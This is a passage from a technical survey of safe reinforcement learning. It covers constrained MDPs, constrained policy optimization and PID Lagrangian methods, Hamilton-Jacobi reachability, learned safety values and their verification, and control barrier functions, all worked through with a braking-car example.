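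The factor comes from the learner's safety margin. Because its cost estimates are imperfect, the learner has to target a cost below the budget by a margin Δ at least as large as the estimation error. It can always lower the cost by Δ by running the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ, which loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward. To keep that loss below ε, both Δ and the estimation error must be below εζ/H, whereas relaxed feasibility allows an error of about ε. The estimation error shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size, so the required sample size grows by a factor of (H/ζ)².

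A better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on ζ. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a lower bound containing 1/ζ² for discounted problems, even when the learner can query a simulator in any state. Wei and colleagues prove the same for long-run averages. The margin ζ is hard to estimate in practice, according to *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), but any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, with more samples.

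### Staying within budget while learning

The figures for strict feasibility apply to the final policy and allow violations during learning. Without further assumptions, such violations are unavoidable, because a learner that knows neither the costs nor the dynamics cannot tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. The usual remedy is to give the learner a policy known to stay under budget by some margin ζ₀.

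The learner can then test an uncertain policy by mixing it with the known one. Let w be the highest cost that the data allow for the uncertain policy, and b an upper bound on the cost of the known one. If w is above the budget, the learner runs the known policy with probability

(w − d)/(w − b)

and the uncertain policy otherwise, which keeps the expected cost at or below d. In the example, a learner that knows slow is free but has never tried fast would set w = 1, and could try fast in 25% of episodes from the start. If its known policy cost 0.24 instead of 0, it could explore in only one episode in 76.

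In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) therefore use the early episodes to look for a safer fallback. Their algorithm finds one with a margin of at least ζ/2 after roughly 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes and then turns to reward. With high probability it meets the expected-cost constraint in every episode (although the actual cost of an episode can still exceed the budget), and its regret is of order

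√K/ζ + 1/(ζ₀ζ)

even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for any algorithm that never violates the constraint, so in these three quantities the result is optimal up to logarithms. The gain can be large. For a million episodes, with ζ = 0.25 and ζ₀ = 0.01, the two terms are 4,000 and 400, ignoring constants and the size of the problem. Their bound for an algorithm that keeps its original fallback is √K/ζ₀, or 100,000.

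Tasks that never end need a different analysis, because a limit on discounted cost may not enforce a limit on the long-run average. Each change in the multiplier also changes the reward the agent plans for, which weakens the bounds for primal-dual methods. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid this by adding the signed violation so far to the state, much as Sauté RL tracks the remaining budget. The penalty for further violations rises with this running total up to a fixed rate, but the reward function on the enlarged state stays the same. Over T steps, both the regret and the signed violation grow in proportion to √T, although later steps below the limit can still cancel earlier violations in the signed total.

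### Constrained policy optimization

These results mostly concern problems with few enough states to list, or with known features in which rewards, costs and dynamics are linear. The simulated four-legged "ant" robot in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) has a state of 32 numbers, and dividing each into ten levels would give 10³² states, too many to list. Achiam and colleagues instead trained neural-network policies directly, with an algorithm (CPO) meant to keep every policy during training close to satisfying the constraint.

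CPO starts from the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s before returning to the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. It estimates the discounted cost of a new policy π from data collected under the current policy π_k:

V_c(π) ≈ V_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The states in this average come from the old policy and the actions from the new one, which is an approximation because the new policy will visit different states. The error is small if the two policies are similar, so CPO allows only new policies within a "trust region", where the average KL divergence from the old policy (a measure of how much the action probabilities differ) is at most δ. It then picks the policy in this region with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget.

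Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after such an update satisfies

V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The bound can be too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, it permits a cost of 140 above the budget, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100 if each step costs at most 1. Tangri and Calliess, whose method inherits this kind of bound, note that it loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks too.

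One version of the update subtracts the possible error from the budget and provably satisfies the constraint at every step if the initial policy satisfies it. Achiam and colleagues did not use this version, because its steps would be too small in practice.

CPO as implemented departs from the theorem in several further ways. It replaces the reward and cost estimates with linear approximations around the current policy, and the divergence with a quadratic one. It estimates the gradients, costs and advantages from sampled episodes, and the theorem does not account for errors in these estimates. A line search then shortens the step until the constraint appears to hold, but this check also relies on sampled estimates. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit and no step in the trust region appears to satisfy the constraint, CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost.

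Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the agent's cost. In tests with a point mass, the ant and a simple humanoid, CPO kept this enlarged cost close to its limit. A primal-dual baseline usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. On one ant task, the baseline stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. A penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

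### Lagrangian deep RL and PID control

Primal-dual methods have remained popular because they are simple. The programmer adds a second critic, a network that estimates future cost the way the usual critic estimates future reward, and updates the multiplier after each batch of episodes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites an earlier benchmark comparison in which Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better.

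Convergence proofs for these methods typically assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. If a proof covers only the average of the policies, it does not apply to the final network, which users normally deploy. Errors in the critics can also cause the multiplier to settle at a value that suits the estimated cost but not the true one.

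Stooke and colleagues observed that the standard multiplier update is a form of integral control, since it adds up past errors. Control engineers know that integral control on its own tends to overshoot and oscillate, and usually combine it with two other terms. Stooke and colleagues did the same:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D max(0, change in cost))

Here e is the latest cost minus the budget, and Σe is the running sum of errors, which cannot fall below zero. The proportional term K_P responds at once to a violation, and the derivative term K_D responds when costs rise, even if they are still within budget. In the one-state example, a proportional term adds friction to the spring equations:

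d²q/dt² = −η(q − 0.25) − K_P dq/dt

The mix now settles at 25% fast instead of circling around it.

Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. The plain Lagrangian method oscillated or overshot in most environments. In a task where a robot dog with 12 joints presses buttons, a proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 while keeping returns high. A faster integral term also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. The derivative term prevented overshoot. These results are empirical, and they left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work.

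*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports that, under PID control, the sum of errors grows very quickly when the budget is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. To address this, it replaces the sum with a weighted average of recent errors. However, this average falls to zero once the cost meets the budget, and the multiplier falls with it. If the constraint needs a positive multiplier, as in the one-state example, the policy can settle only at a cost somewhat above the budget.

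### Measured violations

Tetteh and Fleming's Safety Gymnasium results suggest that these gaps matter in practice. Most of the policies they tested, which were trained with CPO and other standard algorithms, exceeded their average-cost budget. Better critics or a steadier multiplier could fix that. The worst episodes had far higher costs, which would remain possible because the constraint limits only the average. Reducing them requires a different constraint.

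## Computing the largest safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Under a hard constraint, no episode may include a violation, so the agent has to stay inside a safe set at every step. For the braking car, we found the largest safe set, v² ≤ 10x, with a little algebra. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set for general systems with known dynamics, as long as the state has only a few dimensions.

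### The safety value of a state

Let h(s) be the margin to failure in state s, which is negative exactly when s violates the constraint. For the car, h is the distance x to the wall. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin along the best possible trajectory from s:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t)

If V(s) is zero or more, some policy keeps the margin from ever going negative, so s belongs to the largest safe set. If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually fails. V uses the minimum margin over time, whereas a return sums rewards, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a crash.

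The car's margin shrinks until the car stops, so its smallest margin is the distance left at that point. Full braking uses v²/10 metres, and no other policy uses less. Therefore

V(x, v) = x − v²/10

When the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 12 metres from the wall, V is 2. At the same speed but 8 metres away, V is −2, which means the car needs two more metres to stop than it has.

### The recursion

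In discrete time, action a takes the system from s to f(s, a). The smallest margin along a trajectory is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is lower. The agent cannot change h(s), but it can choose the next state, and the best it can achieve from there is V(f(s, a)). So

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

To solve this equation, an algorithm starts with V₀ = h and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, V_k is the smallest margin over the next k steps under the best policy. With one-second steps, the car at 10 m/s and 12 metres has values of 12, 4.5, 2 and 2, so its value stops changing after two rounds. Values never rise from one round to the next, because a longer horizon can only lower the smallest margin. Stopping early can therefore make states look safer than they are. At 8 metres and the same speed, the car's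 value after one round is 0.5, although the car cannot stop in time.

In continuous time, f(s, a) gives the rate at which the state changes, and V changes at the rate ∇V(s)·f(s, a). Applying the recursion to ever shorter time steps leads to

min{ h(s) − V(s), max over a of ∇V(s)·f(s, a) } = 0

Either the current margin is the smallest one ahead (V = h), or the best action holds V constant and no action can increase it. When the car brakes at b m/s², V changes at the rate −v + vb/5. This rate is zero under full braking (b = 5), and when the car coasts (b = 0), V falls by v metres per second. For a finite horizon, the equation gains a time derivative, and solvers work backwards from the final time, where V = h.

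A disturbance d adds an opponent:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }

The opponent moves second, knowing the agent's action. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that real disturbances do not react this way, but one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for whatever action the agent chose. The continuous-time version is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, named partly after Rufus Isaacs, who worked on pursuit games. If a wet road can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s², V becomes x − v²/8, and a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. If it can reduce braking by the full 5 m/s², every moving car is unsafe.

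### The least-restrictive filter

Once V is known, the filter leaves the proposed action unchanged while V is positive. At the boundary, where V = 0, it applies the action that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V. A digital controller acts in steps, so its filter has to check the next state in advance. The filter passes the proposed action if the next state has V ≥ 0 under every disturbance, and otherwise applies the best safe action.

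Suppose the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, again with one-second steps. If the task policy proposes braking at 4 m/s², the car will be 4 metres from the wall at 6 m/s after one step. V is 0.4 there, so the filter passes the command. If the policy proposes coasting, V will be −8, so the filter brakes fully instead.

Induction shows that the filter keeps the system safe. By the recursion, every state with V ≥ 0 has at least one action that leads to another state with V ≥ 0. The filter therefore always has a safe action available, so the state never leaves the safe set. Because the margin h is never below V, it never goes negative.

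Bansal and colleagues describe an experiment in which a quadrotor using a filter of this kind learned to fly by RL without crashing, although the safety analysis modeled it as a point mass.

### The curse of dimensionality

The standard solver stores V on a grid and updates every cell at every time step. At 100 grid points per dimension, the two-dimensional car needs 10⁴ cells. A ten-dimensional quadrotor model (position, velocity, two tilt angles and their rates) needs 10²⁰ cells, or 400 million terabytes at four bytes per cell.

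Faster hardware raises this limit very little. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 grid points per dimension in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, fast enough to recompute the safe set while a robot moves. With 51 points per dimension, the solver took 0.22 seconds, about 13 times as long, because a finer grid has more cells and needs shorter time steps. They write that the exponential scaling is unchanged and that "we only move the constants". Even at 31 points per dimension, a ten-dimensional grid would have about 8 × 10¹⁴ cells. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit for grids at six dimensions.

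Some larger systems can be split into smaller ones and solved separately. With 100 grid points per dimension, splitting ten dimensions into two groups of four and one of two reduces 10²⁰ cells to about 2 × 10⁸. Bansal and colleagues report reachable sets for a ten-dimensional quadrotor computed by decomposition. However, splitting a system that does not fully separate can miss dangers. For one pursuing vehicle and two evading ones, engineers have usually analysed each pair and combined the results. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) shows positions that are safe for every pair on its own, but from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other.

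### Learning the value with a discount

A neural network can represent V without a grid. One way to train it is Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action from observed transitions, so it needs no model of the dynamics. Q-learning cannot use the safety recursion unmodified because the recursion has many solutions. For example, any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies it.

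Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Each application of this rule shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate functions to at most γ times its previous size. The rule therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues, and that the solution approaches the true safety value as γ goes to 1.

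For any smaller γ, the discounted value overestimates safety, because the margin h is never below the true V and mixing in some of h can only raise the value. A car at 10 m/s and 9.5 metres from the wall cannot stop, and its true value is −0.5. With one-second steps and γ = 0.9, its discounted value is about 0.7, so a filter would treat the state as safe. At γ = 0.99, the value is about −0.4, which is correctly negative. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discount as an ad hoc addition, but it made much larger problems accessible. Ganai and colleagues list an 18-dimensional result for the original method, without disturbances, and later variants that take lidar or camera input.

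### Training on the differential equation

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin) trains a network V_θ(s, t) to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation directly. It needs a model of the dynamics but no grid or recorded trajectories. Each training step draws about 65,000 random states, measures the network's error in satisfying the equation at each one, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. Training begins at the end of the horizon, where V equals h, and gradually works backwards in time. The network uses sine functions instead of the usual piecewise-linear units because both the equation and the filter depend on the gradient of V, which piecewise-linear networks represent poorly.

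Bansal and Tomlin's main benchmark is a chase between two aircraft, described by two numbers for relative position and one for relative heading. After 16 hours of training, the network misclassified 0.43% of the state space by volume. Training took 17 hours when the same chase was described with six numbers, three per aircraft, whereas a grid would have needed the square of the original number of cells. A nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles took 20 hours, and a ten-dimensional one with two cars took 25. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to escape the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suspect that many robotic systems have value functions with a simpler structure than their dimension implies.

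### Why a learned value is not a proof

The filter's safety proof is by induction and requires every state with V ≥ 0 to have an action that leads to another such state. A neural network satisfies the recursion only approximately, and one state with the wrong sign is enough to invalidate the proof. A small average error does not rule this out, because the least-restrictive filter lets the task policy go right up to the boundary, where V is near zero and a small error changes its sign. An error in the gradient of V can also make the filter choose the wrong evasive action.

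In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used a DeepReach network that labelled only 0.22% of unsafe states as safe in the three-dimensional aircraft chase. Yet when this network was the filter and the pursuer always turned towards the aircraft, the aircraft collided in 4.6% of runs that started from states verified as safe. An exact V should have prevented all of these collisions.

DeepReach's training penalises errors in either direction equally. ConDR penalises errors that raise V more heavily, and aims slightly below the true value. If the network satisfied the resulting inequality everywhere, its value could never exceed the true one, and its safe set would lie entirely inside the true safe set. The collision rates were as follows:

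| System and starting states | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft chase, 3 dimensions, verified safe | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Aircraft chase, 6 dimensions, verified safe | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Three vehicles, 9 dimensions, unverified | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 dimensions, unverified | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The second row shows how far ConDR is from ideal, because every collision there was avoidable. The last two rows do not show this, because collisions from some of the unverified starts may have been unavoidable with any filter. DeepReach could also reach zero collisions in the first case by intervening earlier, at a value above zero, but it then intervened at least 60% more often than ConDR.

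Givens and colleagues prove their safety theorem for the exact solution of ConDR's modified equation, but the trained networks violated the required inequality at 1% to 3% of sampled states. The networks also cover a fixed horizon, so even an exact one would guarantee safety only over that horizon.

### Checking every state with mixed-integer optimisation

A safety proof does not require the network to equal the true V. It is enough that two conditions hold for every state s with V_θ(s) ≥ 0:

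- The state satisfies the constraint, so h(s) ≥ 0.
- A fixed backup policy leads to a next state that also has V_θ ≥ 0.

These conditions make the states with V_θ ≥ 0 a safe set, though perhaps a much smaller one than the largest. A solver can check them by searching for a counterexample. Most of the network is linear, and the exceptions are units that output y = max(0, z). If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a switch m that is either 0 or 1 turns such a unit into linear constraints:

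y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ um, y ≤ z − l(1 − m)

These force y = z when m = 1 and y = 0 when m = 0. The search becomes a mixed-integer program, and the solver either finds a state that breaks a condition or proves that none exists. Counterexamples go back into the training data. A network with two layers of 32 units has up to 64 switches like m, and so up to 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without trying them, but the problem is NP-hard, and running times can grow very quickly with network size.

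Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, verified a safety Q-function for four small systems, using networks with three to six inputs. With an ordinary network, the verified safe set was empty on all four. A network that multiplies a state part by an action part kept a usable set. The filter runs without a model, but verifying it requires one, because the solver needs a model to compute where each action leads.

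In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) certified systems with two to six state dimensions. They sped up training by searching for whole regions of violations instead of single points. Training for a six-dimensional robot arm took about 29 minutes on average, compared with more than two hours for the previous method. Of the states that the backup policy could keep safe, the certified set contained 97% for a pendulum, 70% for the arm and 45% for a pole balanced on a cart.

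Their proof assumes that a second network, which models the system under the backup policy, is exact throughout the certified set. They also tested the filter on a one-tenth-scale race car. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the unfiltered controller crashed every time and the filtered one never did, although the filter intervened 58% of the time on average. In the verified model, the free corridor had a constant width, but on a real track the width varies. The filter therefore had an extra rule to brake whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified set, which cannot happen if the theorem's assumptions hold.

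### Statistical checks on sampled states

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee but works for larger systems, because the number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension. It gives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which limits an error rate with a stated confidence. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies such bounds to simulated runs. For example, if 10,000 runs from random states in the learned safe set all stay safe, then with 99.9% confidence fewer than 0.07% of the states in the set lead to failure in the simulator.

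Givens and colleagues instead sampled the network's error in the equation. From 200,000 random points, they obtained a bound that holds on 99% of the domain with 99.9% confidence, for systems with up to 13 dimensions. If the bound held everywhere, enlarging the unsafe region by an amount proportional to it would make the filter provably safe. But the error on the remaining 1% has no bound, and Givens and colleagues state that the result is not a formal certificate. Both kinds of bound concern states drawn at random. A task policy seeking reward, or an opponent, may reach the states where the guarantees fail far more often than random sampling would.

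### Sampling the boundary with Pontryagin's principle

Random training states rarely fall on the boundary, where accuracy matters most. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) looks for boundary states using Pontryagin's principle, a classical set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must meet. A trajectory that only just stays safe touches the edge of the allowed set without crossing it, so at that moment its margin is zero and has stopped shrinking. The car's margin shrinks at rate v, so the car must be standing still at the wall. The principle also identifies full braking as the action that leads there. Running the braking motion backwards from the wall for τ seconds gives v = 5τ and x = 2.5τ², which traces out the boundary x = v²/10.

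Dallas and colleagues used such trajectories to train DeepReach networks for a race car with eight state variables. After a short training run, a two-layer network had a failure rate of 30%, compared with 66% using uniform sampling near the track edge. Longer training narrowed the gap and lowered the failure rate to about 8%. On a real car, the filter corrected a human driver's steering and torque around an oval track and kept the car on the track.

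The method makes training more efficient but provides no guarantee. The "ground truth" used to judge the learned safe sets was itself a larger DeepReach network, because nobody can compute the exact safe set for this car.

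## Control barrier functions as safety filters

A safety filter can use a set smaller than the largest safe set, provided it can determine from the current state which actions keep the system inside that set. A control barrier function (CBF), h(s), is non-negative on the safe set, and the filter allows only actions that keep h from falling faster than a set limit. From here on, h denotes the barrier rather than the raw margin to failure. For the car, h = x − v²/10, which is also the safety value from reachability analysis.

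### The barrier condition

The theory applies to control-affine systems, in which the action a enters the dynamics linearly:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

The drift f(s) is how the state changes when the action is zero, and g(s) sets the effect of each part of the action. Both can be nonlinear in the state. For the car, the drift reduces x at the rate v, and braking at b m/s² reduces v at the rate b. The dynamics of many vehicles and robots have this form because forces and torques enter the equations of motion linearly.

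By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(s)·f(s) + ∇h(s)·g(s)a

which is also linear in the action. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the set has an available action for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh(s)

The constant α is positive. More generally, any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh.

A trajectory can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, where h = 0. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system stays inside the set exactly when h is not falling at any point on the boundary, provided the gradient of h is not zero there (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019, *Control Barrier Functions*). On the boundary αh is zero, so the barrier condition reduces to Nagumo's. Inside the set, h may fall, but the maximum rate allowed shrinks as h nears zero. Even if h always falls as fast as the condition permits, it follows h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches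 zero.

The original definition of a control barrier function in effect required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, so a moving car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall. The newer condition is much looser. Ames and colleagues report that it is as loose as possible in the sense that h satisfies it, for some choice of the increasing function, whenever some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary.

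### How α sets the filter's caution

For the car, dh/dt = −v + vb/5, so the condition for a moving car becomes

b ≥ 5 − 5αh/v

When the car is 20 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, h is 10. The car must then brake at 2.5 m/s² or more if α = 0.5, but may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² if α = 2.

A car cruising at 10 m/s has to start braking at 30 metres if α = 0.5, at 15 metres if α = 2 and at 11 metres if α = 10. The least-restrictive filter from reachability analysis would brake only at 10 metres, and then fully. A small α gives gentle, early corrections but makes the trip slower. Raising α lets the task policy act without correction for longer, but relies on hard braking close to the boundary, where a small error matters more.

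### The quadratic program

The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposes:

minimise |a − a_task|² subject to ∇h(s)·f(s) + ∇h(s)·g(s)a ≥ −αh(s)

This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve at every control step. With a single barrier and no limits on the action, it has a closed-form solution. When the proposed action violates the constraint, the filter adds the smallest correction that satisfies it, which points in the direction that raises h fastest.

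Suppose a small robot can set its velocity directly, and h is its distance from the edge of a round obstacle. The condition limits its speed towards the obstacle to αh. If h = 1 metre, α = 0.5 and the policy proposes 1 m/s towards the obstacle and 1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy heads straight for a goal behind the obstacle, it proposes no sideways motion, so the robot slows to a halt in front of the obstacle without hitting it and never reaches the goal.

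The condition can also help after noise has pushed the system out of the set. Outside the set, h is negative, so the condition forces it to rise. Ames and colleagues prove that the system returns to the set if actions that satisfy the condition also exist outside it. The car has no such actions, because once h is negative, the formula requires more braking than the car's limit of 5 m/s².

### When the action works only through a higher derivative

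If the designer uses the distance itself as the barrier, h = x, then dh/dt = −v. Braking does not appear in this derivative, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Braking affects x only through its second derivative. Most position constraints on robots controlled by forces have the same problem.

Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, solve it with a chain of conditions. For two derivatives, they define

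ψ = dh/dt + α₁h

and require dψ/dt + α₂ψ ≥ 0. This keeps ψ from going negative, which in turn keeps h from going negative. Both must be non-negative at the start. A constraint that needs more derivatives gets a longer chain.

For the car, ψ = α₁x − v, so the safe set consists of the states with v ≤ α₁x, and the filter requires

b ≥ (α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂x

At the edge of the set, this becomes b ≥ α₁v. With α₁ = 1, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice what its brakes can do. If the top speed is 20 m/s, α₁ = 0.25 keeps the required braking within 5 m/s². But at 20 m/s the car must then stay at least 80 metres from the wall, although it can stop in 40. At 5 m/s it must stay at least 20 metres away, although it can stop in 2.5.

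Replacing α₁h with another increasing function, √(10h), removes this waste. It gives ψ = √(10x) − v, which is non-negative exactly when v² ≤ 10x, so the chain recovers the largest safe set. However, the square root has infinite slope at the wall, so the theorem's smoothness assumption fails there. Xiao and Belta tried square-root, linear and quadratic functions in simulated cruise control and found that the results depended heavily on the choice.

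### Actuator limits and several barriers

A function that describes the constraint correctly may fail as a barrier because the actuators are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition in every state. Where they are too weak, the quadratic program has no solution and the filter cannot return a safe action. Freire and Nicotra (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy*, note that practitioners often use unproven candidate barriers anyway and add a slack variable, which lets the program violate the condition with a penalty. This performs well with tuning, but it gives up the safety guarantee.

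One way to respect the limits is to build the barrier from a fixed evasive manoeuvre that the actuators can carry out. The barrier is then the safety value from reachability analysis, computed for that manoeuvre instead of the best policy. For the car, braking at only 2.5 m/s² gives x − v²/5, which is a valid barrier but has a smaller safe set. Backup barrier functions are based on such manoeuvres, and *Braking within Barriers* (2025) cites the difficulty of finding barriers under input limits as the motivation for them.

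Barriers that are each valid alone can conflict when combined, because each rules out some actions and together they may rule out all of them. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, observe that most published results cover a single barrier. They prove that upper and lower limits on several outputs never conflict if the controller can steer each output independently, but their proof does not cover limits on the action.

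Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, show how input limits create a conflict between safety constraints. A simulated drone must stay within 500 metres of two radio stations that are 200 metres apart. It is 450 metres from both and flying away at 20.45 m/s, and it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each axis. The ordinary filter allows full outward acceleration. Half a second later, the drone could still satisfy either station's constraint by braking and veering towards that station, but no acceleration satisfies both because it cannot veer both ways at once.

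Their remedy measures the slack that the best available action leaves in the tightest constraint. This margin is negative exactly when the program has no solution. Before each step, the controller considers nine actions between the ordinary filter's choice and the one with the most slack, and predicts the margin half a second ahead for each. It takes the smallest change that keeps the margin above a threshold, or the action with the largest predicted margin if none does.

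In a task with four drones and 20 starting conditions, the ordinary filter reached a point where it had no solution in every run, after about 32 seconds. The look-ahead controller first intervened about 1.5 seconds earlier and completed all 20 runs. When the target was 10% closer, both controllers completed every run, and the look-ahead controller never changed a command. The look-ahead controller checks only one step ahead, so it does not prove that a solution will exist later.

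### Discrete time

Digital controllers hold each action until the next update, but they check the barrier condition only when the action begins. With α = 2, the car at 20 metres and 10 m/s may accelerate at 5 m/s². If the controller updates once a second, the car will be 7.5 metres from the wall and moving at 15 m/s by the next check, where h is −15 and a crash is unavoidable. With updates every 0.1 seconds, h falls only from 10 to 7.95 between checks.

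The natural condition for discrete time is

h(next state) ≥ ρh(current state)

with ρ between 0 and 1. It guarantees that h stays non-negative at every update, but it is usually no longer linear in the action, so the filter loses its simple quadratic program. Another remedy, which *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) describes in earlier work, tightens the continuous-time condition enough to keep the system safe until the next update.

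Short steps do not help much in states where the action has no immediate effect on h. When a car is stopped at the wall, v = 0, so dh/dt is zero whatever the pedal command. The condition therefore holds, and the filter allows full acceleration into the wall. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) explains that in such states a filter lets any action through for at least one step, which can cause violations or rapid switching near the boundary. In *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig add that designers often overlook this problem. They address it with several barriers and an upper bound on the time between updates, and test the method on a quadrotor.

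### Finding a barrier

The filter is easy to run once a valid barrier exists, but Freire and Nicotra describe the systematic design of barriers as an open problem. Engineers can derive a barrier by hand when the physics is simple, as with the car. For a complicated robot, they usually derive it for a simplified model, such as a point that moves in the plane. This approach works in any number of dimensions, but the proof covers only the simplified model.

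**Sum-of-squares programming** automates the algebra for polynomial systems. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative. For the car, x − h = v²/10 is a square, so x ≥ h, and therefore x ≥ 0 wherever h ≥ 0. To prove that a polynomial p is non-negative wherever h ≥ 0, the solver searches for a sum of squares σ such that p − σh is also a sum of squares. Then p ≥ σh ≥ 0 inside the set. If the search succeeds for p = dh/dt + αh under a fixed polynomial control law, it proves the barrier condition.

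When h is known, the search for σ is a convex problem that solvers handle well. When h is also unknown, the product σh makes the problem non-convex, and the usual procedure alternates, fixing one while searching for the other. Ames and colleagues cite barriers found this way for lane keeping and cruise control. The approach needs polynomial dynamics and scales poorly. Certifying a polynomial of degree 8 generally involves a matrix with 15 rows for two state variables, 210 for six and 1,820 for twelve. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) still leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work, which would use a stricter test that needs less computation.

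**Neural barriers** remove the restriction to polynomials. The designer trains a network to satisfy the barrier condition and then has to verify that it does, as with learned safety values. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as the main computational bottleneck.

The method divides the state space into small regions and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics in each. If the worst case within these bounds meets the barrier condition, the whole region passes. If even the best case fails somewhere, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the method splits the region in two and checks each half. On one benchmark, it verified a network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, while the general-purpose solver dReal needed 635 seconds.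 On another, a network of the same size took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions, so the difficulty depends on much more than network size.

A network of piecewise-linear (ReLU) units is linear within each of many regions, so exact methods check every region that the boundary crosses. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) applied this to 24 trained networks for systems with two to six state variables and no control input. Seven of the 24 were invalid. For the six-dimensional system, the check took about six minutes for a network with two layers of eight units and more than eight hours for one with two layers of twelve. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduces the computation by training the network to have fewer linear regions along the boundary.

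### Training with a barrier in the loop

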